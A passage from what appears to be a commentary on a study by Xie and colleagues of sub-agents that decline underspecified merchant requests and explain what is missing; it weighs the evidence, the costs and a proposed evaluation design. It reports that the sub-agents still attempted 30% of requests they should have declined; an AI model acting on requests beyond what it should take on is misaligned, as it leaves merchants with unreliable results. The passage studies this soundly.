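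These results are good evidence that merchants would get better responses, but weaker evidence that they would get more done. The experts rated a shadow deployment, which normally means that the new system processes real requests without sending its replies to users. If that was the case here, no merchant answered its clarifying questions. The study also had no arm in which sub-agents abstained without giving a reason, so it didn't measure how much the explanations helped. The sub-agents still attempted 30% of the requests they should have declined.

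Xie and colleagues put the one-off cost of preparing the data and training at $3,293. Checking each request with a separate model would cost about $90,000 a month for 10 million requests. Neither figure includes the time merchants spend answering questions or the cost of the coordinator's second attempt.

To find out whether explaining an abstention improves the final result, an evaluator could remove a necessary detail from tasks with known answers. One arm would use a model that abstains without explanation, and the other a model that says what is missing. The evaluator would supply the detail only when someone asks for it, let the work continue, and compare the number of tasks solved, the time taken and the number of extra messages. People should play the user in at least some of these tests, since a simulated user who always replies at once would make clarifying questions seem less burdensome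 than they are.
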